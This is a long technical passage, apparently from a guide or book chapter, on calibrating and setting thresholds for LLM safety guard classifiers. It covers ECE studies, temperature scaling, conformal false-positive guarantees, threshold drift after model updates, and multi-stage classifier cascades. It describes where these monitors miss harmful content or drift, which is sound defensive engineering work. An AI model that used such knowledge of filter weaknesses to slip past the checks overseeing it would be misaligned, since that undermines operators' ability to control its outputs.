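*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured expected calibration error (ECE), using 15 bins, for nine open guards on 12 public benchmarks. All nine guards could classify responses, and six could also classify prompts. Average ECE for prompts ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the original Llama Guard. For responses, it ranged from 11.4% to 28.0%. Liu and colleagues treat an ECE above 10% as poor, and every guard's average exceeded that on each task it could do. For Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, most verdicts on one large prompt set had a confidence above 90%.

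ECE varied widely around these averages. WildGuard's was 4.4% on one prompt benchmark and 33.8% on another. A high F1 did not guarantee good calibration. On a set of prompts designed to get past safety measures, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9%. When Liu and colleagues split one response set by the model that wrote the responses, Llama Guard 2's ECE ranged from 5.8% to 39.4%. This last range is weaker evidence of miscalibration than it appears, because the subsets held only 33 to 69 responses. With 15 bins, many bins would have held only a few items, and ECE counts chance deviations in small bins as error.

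ECE also doesn't show whether scores are too high or too low, which an operator needs to know. In Liu and colleagues' figures for three Llama Guard versions, the miss rate is usually much higher than the false-flag rate. Llama Guard 3, for example, missed 34.9% of harmful prompts in the WildGuardMix test set and flagged 4.4% of safe ones. Together with the high confidence, this suggests that its low scores are too low, and that an item it scores at 0.05 is unsafe more than 5% of the time.

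A low ECE can be misleading when harm is rare. Suppose a guard correctly scores 9,990 of 10,000 items near zero and scores the other ten at 0.9, although only one of those ten is unsafe. The average score for the ten exceeds their unsafe rate by 0.8, but they are only a thousandth of the items, so the ECE is about 0.0008. The guard appears almost perfectly calibrated, yet the only scores high enough to trigger a block overstate the risk ninefold. An operator checking calibration on live traffic should therefore examine the high-scoring items separately.

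### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling corrects overconfidence by dividing both logits by a number T before calculating the score. A T above 1 moves scores towards 0.5, and a T below 1 moves them towards 0 or 1. With T = 2, the new odds are the square root of the old odds. A score of 0.95 has odds of 19 to 1, which become 4.4 to 1, so the new score is 0.81. A score of 0.6 becomes 0.55, and a score of 0.5 doesn't change.

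To choose T, the operator

1. collects labelled items and records the guard's two logits for each,
2. recalculates the scores with a trial value of T,
3. averages −ln(q) over the items, where q is the probability the new score gives to the correct label, and
4. repeats this with other values and keeps the T with the lowest average.

The logarithm penalises confident mistakes heavily. A wrong verdict at 99% confidence adds 4.6 to the total before averaging, and temperature scaling with T = 2 reduces this to 2.4.

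Na reduced ResponseGuard's ECE from 4.3% to 1.5% with a single temperature. Liu and colleagues got much less from the method at first. They fitted the temperature on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, and applied it to every other benchmark. Average ECE on prompts fell from 28.5% to 26.3% for Llama Guard and did not change for Llama Guard 3. On responses, average ECE fell for eight of the nine guards, usually by one to three percentage points, and rose for the ninth.

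Most of the shortfall seems to come from fitting T on data that doesn't match the test set. When Liu and colleagues fitted it on 100 items from the training half of WildGuardMix and tested on the other half, Llama Guard's ECE on prompts fell from 28.6% to 19.9%, compared with 26.0% for the XSTest temperature. For Llama Guard 3, the XSTest temperature lowered ECE only from 20.5% to 20.4%, while fitting on the 100 matching items lowered it to 16.4%. A small labelled sample of an operator's own traffic is therefore more useful for fitting T than a larger public set. Even with matching data, though, the error stayed well above 10%, perhaps because a temperature cannot raise scores that are too low without also lowering the high ones.

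### Contextual calibration

Contextual calibration shifts all the scores in one direction and needs no labelled data. It assumes that a guard given a blank input should assign the labels equal probability, so any difference is a bias to remove. The operator gives the guard a blank input, such as a single space, and records the probability of each label. For every real item, the operator then divides each label's probability by the one recorded for the blank input and rescales the two results to add up to 1.

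Llama Guard 3 gave an input of a single space a 90.5% probability of being safe and 9.5% of being unsafe. For a prompt with an unsafe score of 0.30, dividing each probability by the corresponding one for the space gives 0.30 / 0.095 = 3.16 for "unsafe" and 0.70 / 0.905 = 0.77 for "safe". Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives a corrected unsafe score of 3.16 / 3.93, or 0.80. A system with a threshold of 0.5 would pass this prompt before the correction and block it afterwards. The correction raises a raw score of 0.095 to 0.5. That raw score is close to the threshold of about 0.1 at which *SEA-SafeguardBench* found that the F1 of Llama Guard 3 8B peaked. This may be a coincidence, but it fits the other evidence that the model's scores are too low.

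For prompts, Liu and colleagues found contextual calibration the most effective of the methods they tried, since it lowered average ECE for five of six guards. That average depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. Two of the seven prompt benchmarks contain only harmful items, so any method that raises scores will do well on them. On ToxicChat, whose prompts come from real users of a chatbot and are about 87% safe, contextual calibration raised ECE for four of the six guards. The most extreme case was WildGuard, which gave an input of a single space a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the correction multiplied every item's odds of being unsafe by 199. WildGuard's ECE fell almost to zero on the two all-harmful sets but rose from 19.8% to 39.0% on ToxicChat.

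The method assumes that a guard is biased if it rates a blank message as safe. This is doubtful, since a blank message is safe and rating it so is not obviously a sign of bias. When guards classified responses, which requires reading the prompt and reply together, the correction made average ECE worse for seven of nine guards.

Batch calibration, which Liu and colleagues also tested, replaces the blank input with the average score over a batch of unlabelled items. It is a poor fit for a product whose traffic is mostly safe, because an item whose raw score equals the batch average gets a calibrated score of 0.5. With a threshold of 0.5, the system would block everything that looks even slightly less safe than average.

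### Correcting for the base rate

A score calibrated on one mix of safe and unsafe items is not calibrated on another, even if every item's score stays the same. Benchmarks often contain about as many unsafe items as safe ones, while live traffic may contain one unsafe item in 10,000.

Suppose a classifier is perfectly calibrated on data where half the items are unsafe. Of the items it scores at 0.9, nine are unsafe for each one that is safe. Since the two groups are equally large, an unsafe item must be nine times as likely as a safe one to get that score. In traffic with one unsafe item for every 9,999 safe ones, the odds for an item scored 0.9 are therefore 9 to 9,999, which is a probability of about 0.09%, or one in 1,100. The general formula is

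new odds = score / (1 − score) × [π_new / (1 − π_new)] ÷ [π_old / (1 − π_old)]

where π_old is the base rate in the calibration data and π_new is the base rate in the traffic.

The correction changes where the cost rule puts the threshold. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a wrongful block, the rule's threshold of 1% corresponds to 0.99 on this classifier's uncorrected scores. If a miss is only nine times as bad, the threshold of 10% corresponds to 0.9991. When harm is this rare, lenient and strict thresholds both fall in the top hundredth of the scale, where an overconfident guard's scores cluster.

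LLaDA-Guard, the guard in *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), hides some of the words in a text and measures how well it can restore them, once assuming the text is unsafe and once assuming it is safe. The difference between the two log-likelihoods measures how strongly the words favour one label. *Safety Reconstructed* converts this difference into a probability by assuming that unsafe and safe texts are equally common. For any other base rate π of unsafe texts, the operator would first add ln(π / (1 − π)) to the difference. If one text in 10,000 is unsafe, this means subtracting 9.2.

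The formula holds only if the benchmark and live traffic differ solely in their proportion of unsafe items. That is rarely true, because benchmark designers choose difficult safe items. XSTest's safe prompts, for example, are written to resemble dangerous ones, which most live requests do not. If ordinary safe items are one-tenth as likely as the benchmark's to score 0.9, the true probability in the example is about 0.9% rather than 0.09%. The formula's estimate is still a better starting point than 90%, but an operator who needs the actual number has to label a sample of high-scoring items from live traffic.

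### When calibration matters

Temperature scaling, contextual calibration and the base-rate correction do not change the order of items by score, so any rule that uses only this order gives the same result with or without them.

The false-positive budget is such a rule. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 2 might move the threshold from 0.90 to 0.75, but the same safe and harmful items would score at or above it. Recall floors and review caps work the same way. An operator who uses any of these rules can ignore calibration as long as the threshold moves with the scores. Leaving the threshold at 0.90 after applying the temperature would silently make the filter more lenient.

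Applying the cost rule item by item is different because it compares the score with a number from outside the classifier. The same is true of any arrangement that gives a score a fixed meaning, such as blocking automatically above 0.9 and sending the rest to reviewers, or using one threshold for several categories of harm or several languages.

Good ranking and good calibration often don't go together. *Safety Reconstructed* compared 13 guards on public benchmarks. Qwen3Guard 8B ranked items best, with an average area under the precision-recall curve of 94.1 out of 100, against 92.7 for LLaDA-Guard. But its average expected calibration error (ECE) was 13.8%, while LLaDA-Guard's was 8.8%, the lowest of the 13. Llama Guard 3 8B had the second-lowest ECE, 9.5%, but ranked items worse than most, with an area of 87.3. Qwen3Guard also made substantially more mistakes than LLaDA-Guard at confidence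 above 90%.

Qwen3Guard's poor calibration should not matter to an operator with a false-positive budget. Poor calibration is also easier to fix than poor ranking, which rescaling the scores cannot improve. The comparison used uncorrected scores, and a temperature fitted on matching data might close some of the calibration gap.

ECE figures from separate papers are hard to compare. On ToxicChat, Llama Guard 3 8B had an ECE of 14.5% in the study by Liu and colleagues and 7.7% in *Safety Reconstructed*, while WildGuard had 19.8% and 8.0%. Both papers tested the same guards, so differences in instructions, binning or data preparation probably account for the gaps.

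Na found that when ResponseGuard abstained on the half of cases in which it was least confident, its error rate on the rest fell from 17.2% to 5.5%. He credits its calibrated scores, but the improvement comes from how the scores rank cases. Rescaling them with a temperature would change their calibration but leave the same half of cases at the bottom. Calibration does make it possible to predict the 5.5% error rate without labels.

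### Scores tied at zero or one

An operator can choose a threshold to fit a false-positive budget even if the scores are badly calibrated, but the scores need to differ from one another. Suppose a guard gives a score of exactly 1 to 770 of 1,000 unsafe items and 150 of 1,000 safe ones, and 0 to everything else. The operator can flag all the items that score 1, for 77% recall and a 15% false-positive rate, or flag nothing. No threshold gives a false-positive rate of 1%. Flagging a random one in 15 of the items that score 1 would meet a 1% budget, but recall would fall to about 5%. Temperature scaling can't break the ties, because it gives items with equal scores the same new score.

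Guards that write out their reasoning before the verdict, like the one in Na's comparison, come close to this. Some ties of this kind come only from rounding. Scores of 0.9999 and 0.99999 both print as 1.000, but they correspond to logit differences of 9.2 and 11.5, so an operator who stores the logits can still tell the items apart. Storing logits doesn't solve the whole problem, though. Chegini and colleagues plotted scores on the logit scale for QwQ-32B, a general reasoning model used as a classifier, and found that more safe items reached the very top of the range with reasoning than without it, so the order itself was worse there.

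Asking a model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 also produces tied scores. Chegini and colleagues compared these stated scores with scores from the label tokens, again using QwQ-32B. The table gives average recall over nine safety test sets at a 1% false-positive rate.

| | Score from label tokens | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 30.6% | 10.0% |
| With reasoning | 16.8% | 15.5% |

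Without reasoning, stated confidence gave zero recall on five of the nine sets. The two kinds of score put items in broadly similar order, with an average rank correlation above 0.8. Chegini and colleagues attribute the difference to the small number of distinct confidence values the model outputs, which leaves too few places to put a threshold.

They tried two remedies. Telling the reasoning model to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain raised its recall on ToxicChat from 21.5% to 40.1% at a 1% false-positive rate, although classifying without reasoning still worked better overall. They also averaged the scores from a run with reasoning and a run without, but tested this on detecting false statements rather than unsafe ones. On one set of questions about Covid-19, recall was 26.6% without reasoning, 70.6% with it and 79.2% for the average. So reasoning does not always hurt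 at low false-positive rates, and it helped on that set because the model rarely labelled true statements false to begin with. Averaging may also work for safety classification, but it requires two runs per item, one of them slow.

### Guards with a middle label

Some guards have a third label between "safe" and "unsafe", which lets the operator choose how strict to be without using scores. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a "controversial" label that counts as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode. This is useful when the operator sees only the guard's written answer. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic language models, uses a script to extract the label from the text that the 8B version of Qwen3Guard generates.

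The two modes amount to two thresholds. Suppose the guard labels 100 unsafe and 900 safe items as follows:

| | Labelled unsafe | Labelled controversial | Labelled safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe items | 70 | 20 | 10 |
| Safe items | 9 | 81 | 810 |

Loose mode has 70% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. Strict mode has 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate, and it is the better choice if a miss is more than about four times as bad as a wrongful block (81/20). An operator who can accept a false-positive rate of at most 3% would have to use loose mode, even though its rate is well below that limit. If the label tokens' logits are available, adding the probabilities of "unsafe" and "controversial" gives a continuous score, so the operator is not limited to these two modes.

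The gap between the modes can be very large. In one comparison in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the 4B version's F1 was 84.8 in strict mode and 40.5 in loose mode. The report's average scores are somewhat flattering because they use the better mode for each benchmark, which an operator could identify only with labelled items. The mode also affects calibration. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Qwen3Guard in strict mode had an ECE of 26.9% on OpenAI's moderation benchmark. Strict mode counts disputed content as unsafe, which raises the guard's scores on items that a benchmark may label safe. Some of the error may therefore come from a policy difference, which temperature scaling would not correct.

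## Whether a threshold holds on new traffic

An operator can set a threshold to meet a false-positive budget without calibrating the scores, because only the order of the scores matters. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) studies systems that hand some inputs to a simpler model. Recalibrating the scores cut expected calibration error from 0.18 to 0.06 but changed the share of inputs handed over by at most 2.5 percentage points, and the threshold's guarantee held either way. However, the operator sets the threshold on items already collected, while the false-positive budget has to hold on items that arrive later.

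### Cutting at a quantile

To set a threshold for a target false-positive rate α, the operator

1. collects n safe items that played no part in training or tuning the classifier,
2. scores them with the final version of the classifier,
3. sorts the scores from lowest to highest, and
4. takes the score ranked k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up, and flags every new item that scores above it.

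*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) uses this rule to detect manipulated inputs to image classifiers. The rule comes from conformal prediction, a family of methods that turn any model's scores into decisions with a guaranteed error rate.

The guarantee holds if a new safe item comes from the same source as the n reference items, so that reordering all n + 1 items would not change their joint probability. Statisticians call this exchangeability. The new item is then equally likely to take any place when the items are ordered by score. It scores above the reference item ranked k only if it takes one of the top n + 1 − k places, which happens with probability at most α. The guarantee requires no assumptions about the classifier, so a poor classifier gets the same guarantee but has lower recall.

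For a target of 0.1%, the operator needs at least 999 safe items. With exactly 999, k is 999 and the threshold is the highest score. With 998, k is still 999, but there is no 999th score, so the rule flags nothing. With 100,000 items, k is 99,901, which is the hundredth-highest score and the same threshold that simple counting gives. The "+ 1" in the formula matters only for small samples.

### How many safe items

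The guarantee is an average over all the reference sets the operator might have drawn, as Angelopoulos and Bates explain in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), but an operator draws only one. With 999 items and the threshold at the highest score, the true rate exceeds 0.1% whenever the sample contains none of the highest-scoring 0.1% of safe traffic, which has a probability of 0.999^999, or about 37%. There is also a 5% chance that the true rate is above 0.3%, three times the target.

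Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, give the general formula. If the threshold is the score ranked k, the probability that the true rate exceeds α is at most

Σ (from j = k to n) C(n, j) × (1 − α)^j × α^(n − j)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. An operator who wants 95% confidence takes the lowest k for which this sum is 5% or less. In a simulation by Tong and colleagues, thresholds that met a 5% target on the sample exceeded it on the full population about half the time. The table applies the formula to a target of 0.1%.

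| Safe items | Conformal threshold | Chance that the true rate exceeds 0.1% | 95% range of the true rate | Threshold for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 999 | Highest score | 37% | 0.003% to 0.37% | None exists |
| 3,000 | 3rd highest | 42% | 0.02% to 0.24% | Highest score |
| 10,000 | 10th highest | 46% | 0.05% to 0.17% | 5th highest |
| 100,000 | 100th highest | 49% | 0.08% to 0.12% | 84th highest |

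Under the conformal rule, more items don't make an overshoot less likely, but they make it much smaller. They also reduce how far the operator has to raise the threshold to be confident of avoiding one. With 3,000 items, the operator has to move it from the third-highest score to the highest, which may lower recall a lot. With 100,000, the move is from the hundredth-highest score to the eighty-fourth.

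The 3,000 in the table comes from the "rule of three". If a filter flags none of n safe items, its false-positive rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, because (1 − 3/n)^n is roughly 5%. For a bound of 0.1%, the exact minimum is 2,995 items with no flags. If the filter flags one item, the minimum rises to about 4,700. An operator can use the rule to check a threshold that somebody else set, provided the items are fresh and the operator doesn't adjust the threshold until the check passes.

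Measuring a rate precisely takes more data than bounding it. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) recommends about 4/(r²p) safe items to estimate a rate p to within a relative error r. A rate of 0.1% therefore requires about 16,000 items for a relative error of 50% and 64,000 for 25%. A rate of 0.01% requires ten times as many. The operator needs a separate sample of this size for each language or product in which the rate should hold.

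Small samples produce unstable thresholds. *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision–Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026) tests a detector for marks hidden in generated content. With a 5% target, the rate averaged 4.84% over 20 random splits of the data, but individual splits ranged from 2.38% to 8.62%. All these calculations also assume that items are independent, which is often untrue of chat logs. Three thousand messages from 30 users contain far less information than the same number from 3,000 users.

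### ConformalGuard

In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) tested the quantile method on language models that screen e-mail for phishing and spam. They set thresholds for a 1% false-positive rate on 2,000 legitimate e-mails, then tested them on 3,911 other legitimate e-mails and 4,080 unwanted ones. They compared this method with choosing a threshold on a separate validation set.

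| Scorer | False-positive rate, validation threshold | False-positive rate, conformal | Recall, validation threshold | Recall, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.8% | 0.6% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 0.1% | 88.7% | 56.4% |

With Claude as the scorer, the conformal threshold wrongly flagged about 125 fewer legitimate e-mails and missed about 255 more unwanted ones. Temperature scaling made no difference. Claude returned only 11 distinct scores, so many e-mails shared the same score.

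Tied scores may explain the improvement. A threshold placed on a score that many e-mails share can flag all of them, whereas the conformal rule moves up to the next score. The conformal correction can't explain the improvement, because with 2,000 items and a 1% target the formula picks the twentieth-highest score, just as simple counting would. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, since the validation set held 1,705 legitimate e-mails, and a true rate of 4% would put about 68 of them over a threshold meant to allow 17. If ties are responsible, an operator who handled them carefully could get much the same result without the conformal formula.

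Bista and colleagues would reject GPT-4o as a scorer at this target because its recall is low. Averaging three runs, with some randomness in the model's answers, increased the number of distinct scores from 33 for a single such run to 105. It also raised recall from 28.5% to 73.2%, with the false-positive rate still near 0.5%. Operators who use a general language model to grade generated text could try the same remedy, at three times the cost.

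The quantile method can be used unchanged on generated text and images, but the error rates in the table do not apply to them. Spam is easier to define than most safety policies, so labels for generated content will contain more mistakes. An output filter also needs reference items from the generator it will check, because human-written text may score differently. Even within e-mail, when Bista and colleagues set BERT's threshold on legitimate messages from one archive and tested it on another, the false-positive rate was 2.1% instead of 1%.

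### Guarantees for other kinds of error

A false-positive rate counts every wrongful block equally. Conformal risk control extends the quantile method to graded losses, such as 1 for blocking a medical question and 0.1 for blocking a joke. The operator picks the lowest threshold for which

n/(n + 1) × L + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

where L is the average loss on the reference items and B is the largest possible loss. With 999 safe items, a maximum loss of 1 and a target of 1%, the measured average has to be at most about 0.9%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves that the expected loss on a new item is then at most α, if the items are exchangeable and the loss never increases as the threshold moves in the stricter direction for that loss. Here that direction is up, since a higher threshold blocks fewer safe items.

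The share of flags that are wrong does not meet the second condition, because precision can fall as the threshold rises. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) shows that without this condition the real loss can exceed the target by almost any amount. *Learn then Test* (2021) does not need the condition because it treats each candidate threshold as a hypothesis to test. The operator calculates how likely the observed results would be if a threshold's true error were above the target, and keeps only the thresholds for which this probability is low enough after correcting for the number of tests.

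One way to make the correction is to test the thresholds in a fixed order and stop at the first failure. With 3,000 safe items and a target of 0.1%, the operator starts with a high threshold and works down. A threshold that flags nothing passes, because a filter with a true rate of 0.1% would flag nothing only 4.97% of the time. A threshold that flags one item fails, because the same filter would flag one item or fewer 20% of the time. For the false-positive rate, Learn then Test therefore gives the same answer as the rule of three. It also covers error measures that do not consistently rise or fall as the threshold changes. Both methods can limit missed harm as well, given a representative set of harmful items.

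### Prompts from real users

All these guarantees depend on exchangeability, and a low target false-positive rate makes them very sensitive to small changes in traffic. Suppose a product with a false-positive rate of 0.1% adds a health feature. Health questions then make up 1% of its safe traffic, and the filter flags 30% of them. Even if the other traffic stays the same, the overall false-positive rate rises to about 0.4%.

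In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) measured how much false-positive rates change between a test set and real use. They studied detectors that read a generator's internal activations to find prompts written to get around its safety training. They set each threshold for a 5% false-positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, then applied it to prompts that people had typed into chatbots. One detector, MTK, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the safe prompts in ToxicChat, depending on the generator. On WildChat, another collection, the false-positive rate exceeded 5% for 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and generator.

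With only 200 reference prompts, chance could produce a rate of up to about 9%, but most results were higher. Tehabsim and colleagues also set MTK's threshold on equally few ToxicChat prompts, and the rate was lower than with Dolly, so the source of the prompts mattered as well as the number. Thresholds transferred between ToxicChat and WildChat with less error than thresholds set on Dolly.

Resetting the thresholds on real prompts brought false-positive rates close to 5% but lowered recall sharply. For MTK on Llama-2, the false-positive rate fell from 23.6% to 5.4% and average recall from 96.5% to 57.0%. Much of the detector's original recall had come from a threshold that was too low for real traffic. A developer who reports recall from one dataset and a false-positive rate from another can therefore present a combination that the filter never achieves in use.

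An operator can leave a margin by setting the threshold stricter than the target requires. *CARE* (2026), a method for catching omissions in machine-written medical summaries, had such a margin. When thresholds set on one dataset were applied to another, the error stayed within the 15% target in 19 of 20 cases and reached 15.5% in the other. A margin is not enough for larger changes. In *CyberCane* (2026), conventional phishing filters with a 1% false-positive limit flagged 20% to 23% of legitimate messages in a newer collection. Even thresholds that had flagged no legitimate messages in validation flagged 9% to 14%.

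### A new generator

Some filters, called probes, read the generator's internal activations, and updating the generator changes those activations. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set probe thresholds for a 1% false-positive rate, then replaced the generator with a later version without changing the probes or thresholds. In the worst of 18 comparisons, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In another comparison, it fell to about a twentieth of its earlier value, and recall fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. The second failure is harder to notice because fewer users complain.

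Nine of the comparisons started from a base model, usually replaced by its chat version, and the false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of them. The other nine were updates between chat models or steps in their training. The rate doubled in two of these, fell by more than half in one and changed less in the other six. Product updates are usually more like the second group, so the worst figure probably overstates the typical risk. Shire and Kim don't attribute the difference to the type of update, because the two groups also differed in how the model received the prompts.

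The area under the ROC curve changed by at most 0.0058 across the 18 comparisons, because the probes still ranked harmful prompts above safe ones even though all the scores had shifted relative to the threshold. In a wider set of 156 tests across the models' layers, a check based on this area detected only 1.9% of the serious changes. Shire and Kim's alternative, which compares the mean and spread of the scores on stored safe prompts before and after the update, detected 91.8% of them and did not flag 89.8% of the other cases.

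The operator can fix this by scoring the stored safe prompts again with the new generator and resetting the threshold to the quantile of the new scores. With 1,000 prompts, this brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target in the nine comparisons that tested it. A guard that reads only the text of the user's prompt doesn't have this problem, because changing the generator doesn't change the prompt. A guard that reads outputs may have this problem, because a new generator writes differently. For that guard, the operator has to generate new answers to the stored prompts and label them before resetting the threshold.

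### A new version of the classifier

When a vendor retrains a classifier, a raw score of 0.9 may come to mean something different, and customers who had set a threshold of 0.9 get a stricter or more lenient filter without being told. Cisco gives the example of a customer whose filter flags one safe request in 1,000 and who should not find it flagging one in 200 after an update. Its published method, which Berlin developed, replaces the raw score with one tied to the false-positive rate:

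| Published score | Share of safe items at or above it |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10% |
| 0.30 | 1% |
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 0.01% |
| 0.85 | 0.001% |

For each release, the vendor scores a large set of safe items, calculates the false-positive rate at each raw score, and converts that rate to the fixed scale. Between the listed values, the scale is linear in the logarithm of the rate, so a rate of 0.03% corresponds to about 0.60. The vendor ships the conversion with the classifier. If a rate of 0.1% falls at a raw score of 0.62 in one version and 0.91 in the next, both scores convert to 0.50, and a customer who blocks at 0.50 keeps the same target false-positive rate. The published score represents this rate, not the probability that an item is unsafe.

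Berlin tested the method on credit-card fraud, fitting the conversion on 59,706 legitimate transactions and checking it on 139,315 others. For a target of 0.1%, the measured rate was 0.1005%, and for a target of 0.01%, it was 0.0093%. The second figure rests on 13 transactions, so the true rate could plausibly be from 0.005% to 0.016%. Both sets came from a random division of the same data, and the test used one version of one classifier. The test shows the conversion is accurate when traffic doesn't change, but it didn't measure how well the conversion works after retraining or on a customer whose traffic differs from the vendor's. Cisco says users of the method still need fresh safe data and checks for drift.

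The conversion doesn't hold recall steady, so the vendor has to compare that between versions separately.

### Mislabelled reference items and users who adapt

Harmful items in a "safe" reference set push the threshold up. Suppose an operator sets the threshold at the hundredth-highest score among 100,000 items, aiming for a 0.1% false-positive rate, and 40 of the top hundred are actually harmful. Only 60 safe items then score that high, so the true false-positive rate is about 0.06% and recall is lower than it could have been at 0.1%. In the worst case, harmful items account for all the flags the target rate allows. Shire and Kim placed ten harmful prompts, chosen for their high scores, among 1,000 reference items and reset the threshold for a 1% rate. The probe then caught between 0.6% and 1.7% of harmful prompts.

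Cleaning the set with the existing filter causes the opposite error. If that filter flags 0.1% of safe traffic and the operator discards everything it flags, the reference set loses its highest-scoring safe items. A new threshold at the top 0.1% of what remains would flag about 0.2% of real safe traffic. Bista and colleagues warn of the same kind of bias in e-mail data, where "confirmed" legitimate messages are often ones that a filter or a reviewer has already passed. Having people label a random sample that includes flagged items corrects this bias. The highest-scoring items need the most attention because they determine the threshold.

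People who learn what a filter catches and change their requests to avoid it lower its recall but don't directly affect its false-positive rate. A sudden increase in harmful requests doesn't affect that rate either, as *Confidently Wrong* (2026) shows for detectors with fixed scores and thresholds. But an ordinary user whose harmless question is blocked may reword it or send it several times, which changes the safe traffic that the threshold depends on. Reference items collected before launch can't reflect this change, which is a reason to collect a new set soon after launch.

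Between resets, the operator can watch the flag rate, which needs no labels. At threshold A in the earlier example, the filter flags about 10,950 of 10 million exchanges a day, and about 950 of those flags are correct. If the daily count rises to 20,000, either the false-positive rate has nearly doubled or harmful exchanges have become about ten times as common. Reviewing 200 random flags would show which, because about 5% would be correct in the first case and about half in the second.

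Smaller changes take longer to detect. In *Available Guardrails* (2026), which studies systems that answer only when confident, monitoring detected a 2.5% shift in the relation between inputs and correct answers within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time. An operator who waits for an alarm will therefore serve much traffic at the wrong error rate. It is safer to reset the threshold on fresh safe items at regular intervals and after every change to the generator, the classifier or the product.

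## Several classifiers, and what happens after a flag

Resetting a threshold on fresh traffic keeps one classifier's false-positive rate near its target. But most products run several classifiers, and the overall effect on users depends on how the system combines their decisions. What the system does with a flagged item also matters, because it determines how much harm a false flag does and therefore how many false flags are acceptable.

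### When any filter can block

The simplest arrangement blocks an exchange if any filter flags it. Suppose a prompt filter and a reply filter each wrongly flag 0.1% of safe exchanges. If they always err on the same exchanges, their combined rate is 0.1%, and if they never do, it is 0.2%. If their errors are independent, the combined rate is

1 − (1 − F_prompt) × (1 − F_reply)

or 0.1999%. A product that checks prompts and replies for four categories of harm has eight filters, which at 0.1% each could wrongly block up to 0.8% of safe exchanges. Recall rises in the same way. Two filters that each catch 80% of harmful exchanges catch 96% between them if their misses are independent, but still only 80% if they miss the same ones.

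An operator with a total budget of 0.1% can allow each of the eight filters 0.0125%. The combined rate then cannot exceed the budget, however the errors overlap. But this wastes part of the budget if the filters often flag the same safe items. Confirming each filter's rate also takes about 24,000 safe items instead of 3,000, by the rule of three. It is simpler to run all the filters on the same reference traffic and count the items that at least one flags.

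An equal split of the allowed false flags is also rarely best. Suppose another 1,000 false flags a day would let the prompt filter catch 5 harmful exchanges that the reply filter misses, or let the reply filter catch 20 that the prompt filter misses. The operator should lower the reply filter's threshold and raise the prompt filter's until an extra false flag on either filter would catch equally many harmful exchanges that the other misses. An accurate filter may therefore need a high threshold if another filter already catches most of the same exchanges.

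### A cheap classifier in front of an expensive one

A cascade runs a classifier that needs little compute on all traffic and sends only the items it flags to a second, more accurate classifier that needs more. In the basic version, the system blocks an item only if both classifiers flag it. A false flag from the first classifier alone uses some extra compute but doesn't affect the user, so the operator can set its threshold very low. Its misses matter more, because they never reach the second classifier. If the first classifier catches 99% of harmful items and the second catches 90% of those, the cascade catches about 89%.

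The computing cost per item is

c_cheap + e × c_expensive

where e is the share of traffic that the cheap classifier escalates.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a cascade they built at Anthropic to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They set the first classifier's threshold to flag the vast majority of examples from earlier attack tests, and the second's so that, running alone, it would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic to it. By the formula, the cascade therefore used about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much compute as running the second classifier on everything. The first classifier accounted for 77% of the cascade's compute, matching the share they report.

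To reduce compute further, Cunningham and colleagues had to make the first stage use less, so they replaced it with a linear probe, which calculates a score from activations that the generator already produces. They estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic. Because the probe itself adds almost no compute, the formula gives a total of about 0.055, an eighth of the earlier cascade's 0.43, and they report a reduction of roughly that size.

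OpenAI also uses cascades, but according to Cunningham and colleagues, its low-compute first stage detects topics, such as biology, instead of signs of an attack. A topic filter also escalates students' homework questions on those topics, which is acceptable as long as the next classifier can identify them as homework.

### Averaging scores

In the final Anthropic system, the expensive classifier does not decide alone. For each escalated exchange, the system averages the two logits:

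z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Suppose the probe's logit is 3 (a score of 0.95) and the classifier's is −5 (a score of 0.007). The average is −0.6 (a score of 0.35). With a threshold of 0.5, the system would pass this exchange, but a rule that blocked whenever either score reached 0.5 would stop it.

The average lies between the two logits, so at a given threshold, averaging flags every exchange that both classifiers flag and none that both pass. It produces fewer false positives than letting either classifier block on its own. The operator can therefore lower the threshold and still stay within the same false-positive limit, which catches exchanges that both classifiers score as moderately suspicious.

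Averaging helps most when the classifiers make different mistakes. On attack attempts, the rankings of the probe and the external classifier agreed less than those of two external classifiers. The probe and the small external classifier together stopped more attacks than either did alone, while pairing two external classifiers helped only modestly. Cunningham and colleagues chose each pair's weights on the same data they used to compare the pairs, which inflates the results somewhat. But equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and the classifier, so choosing the weights this way probably explains little of the improvement.

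### Checking text as it streams
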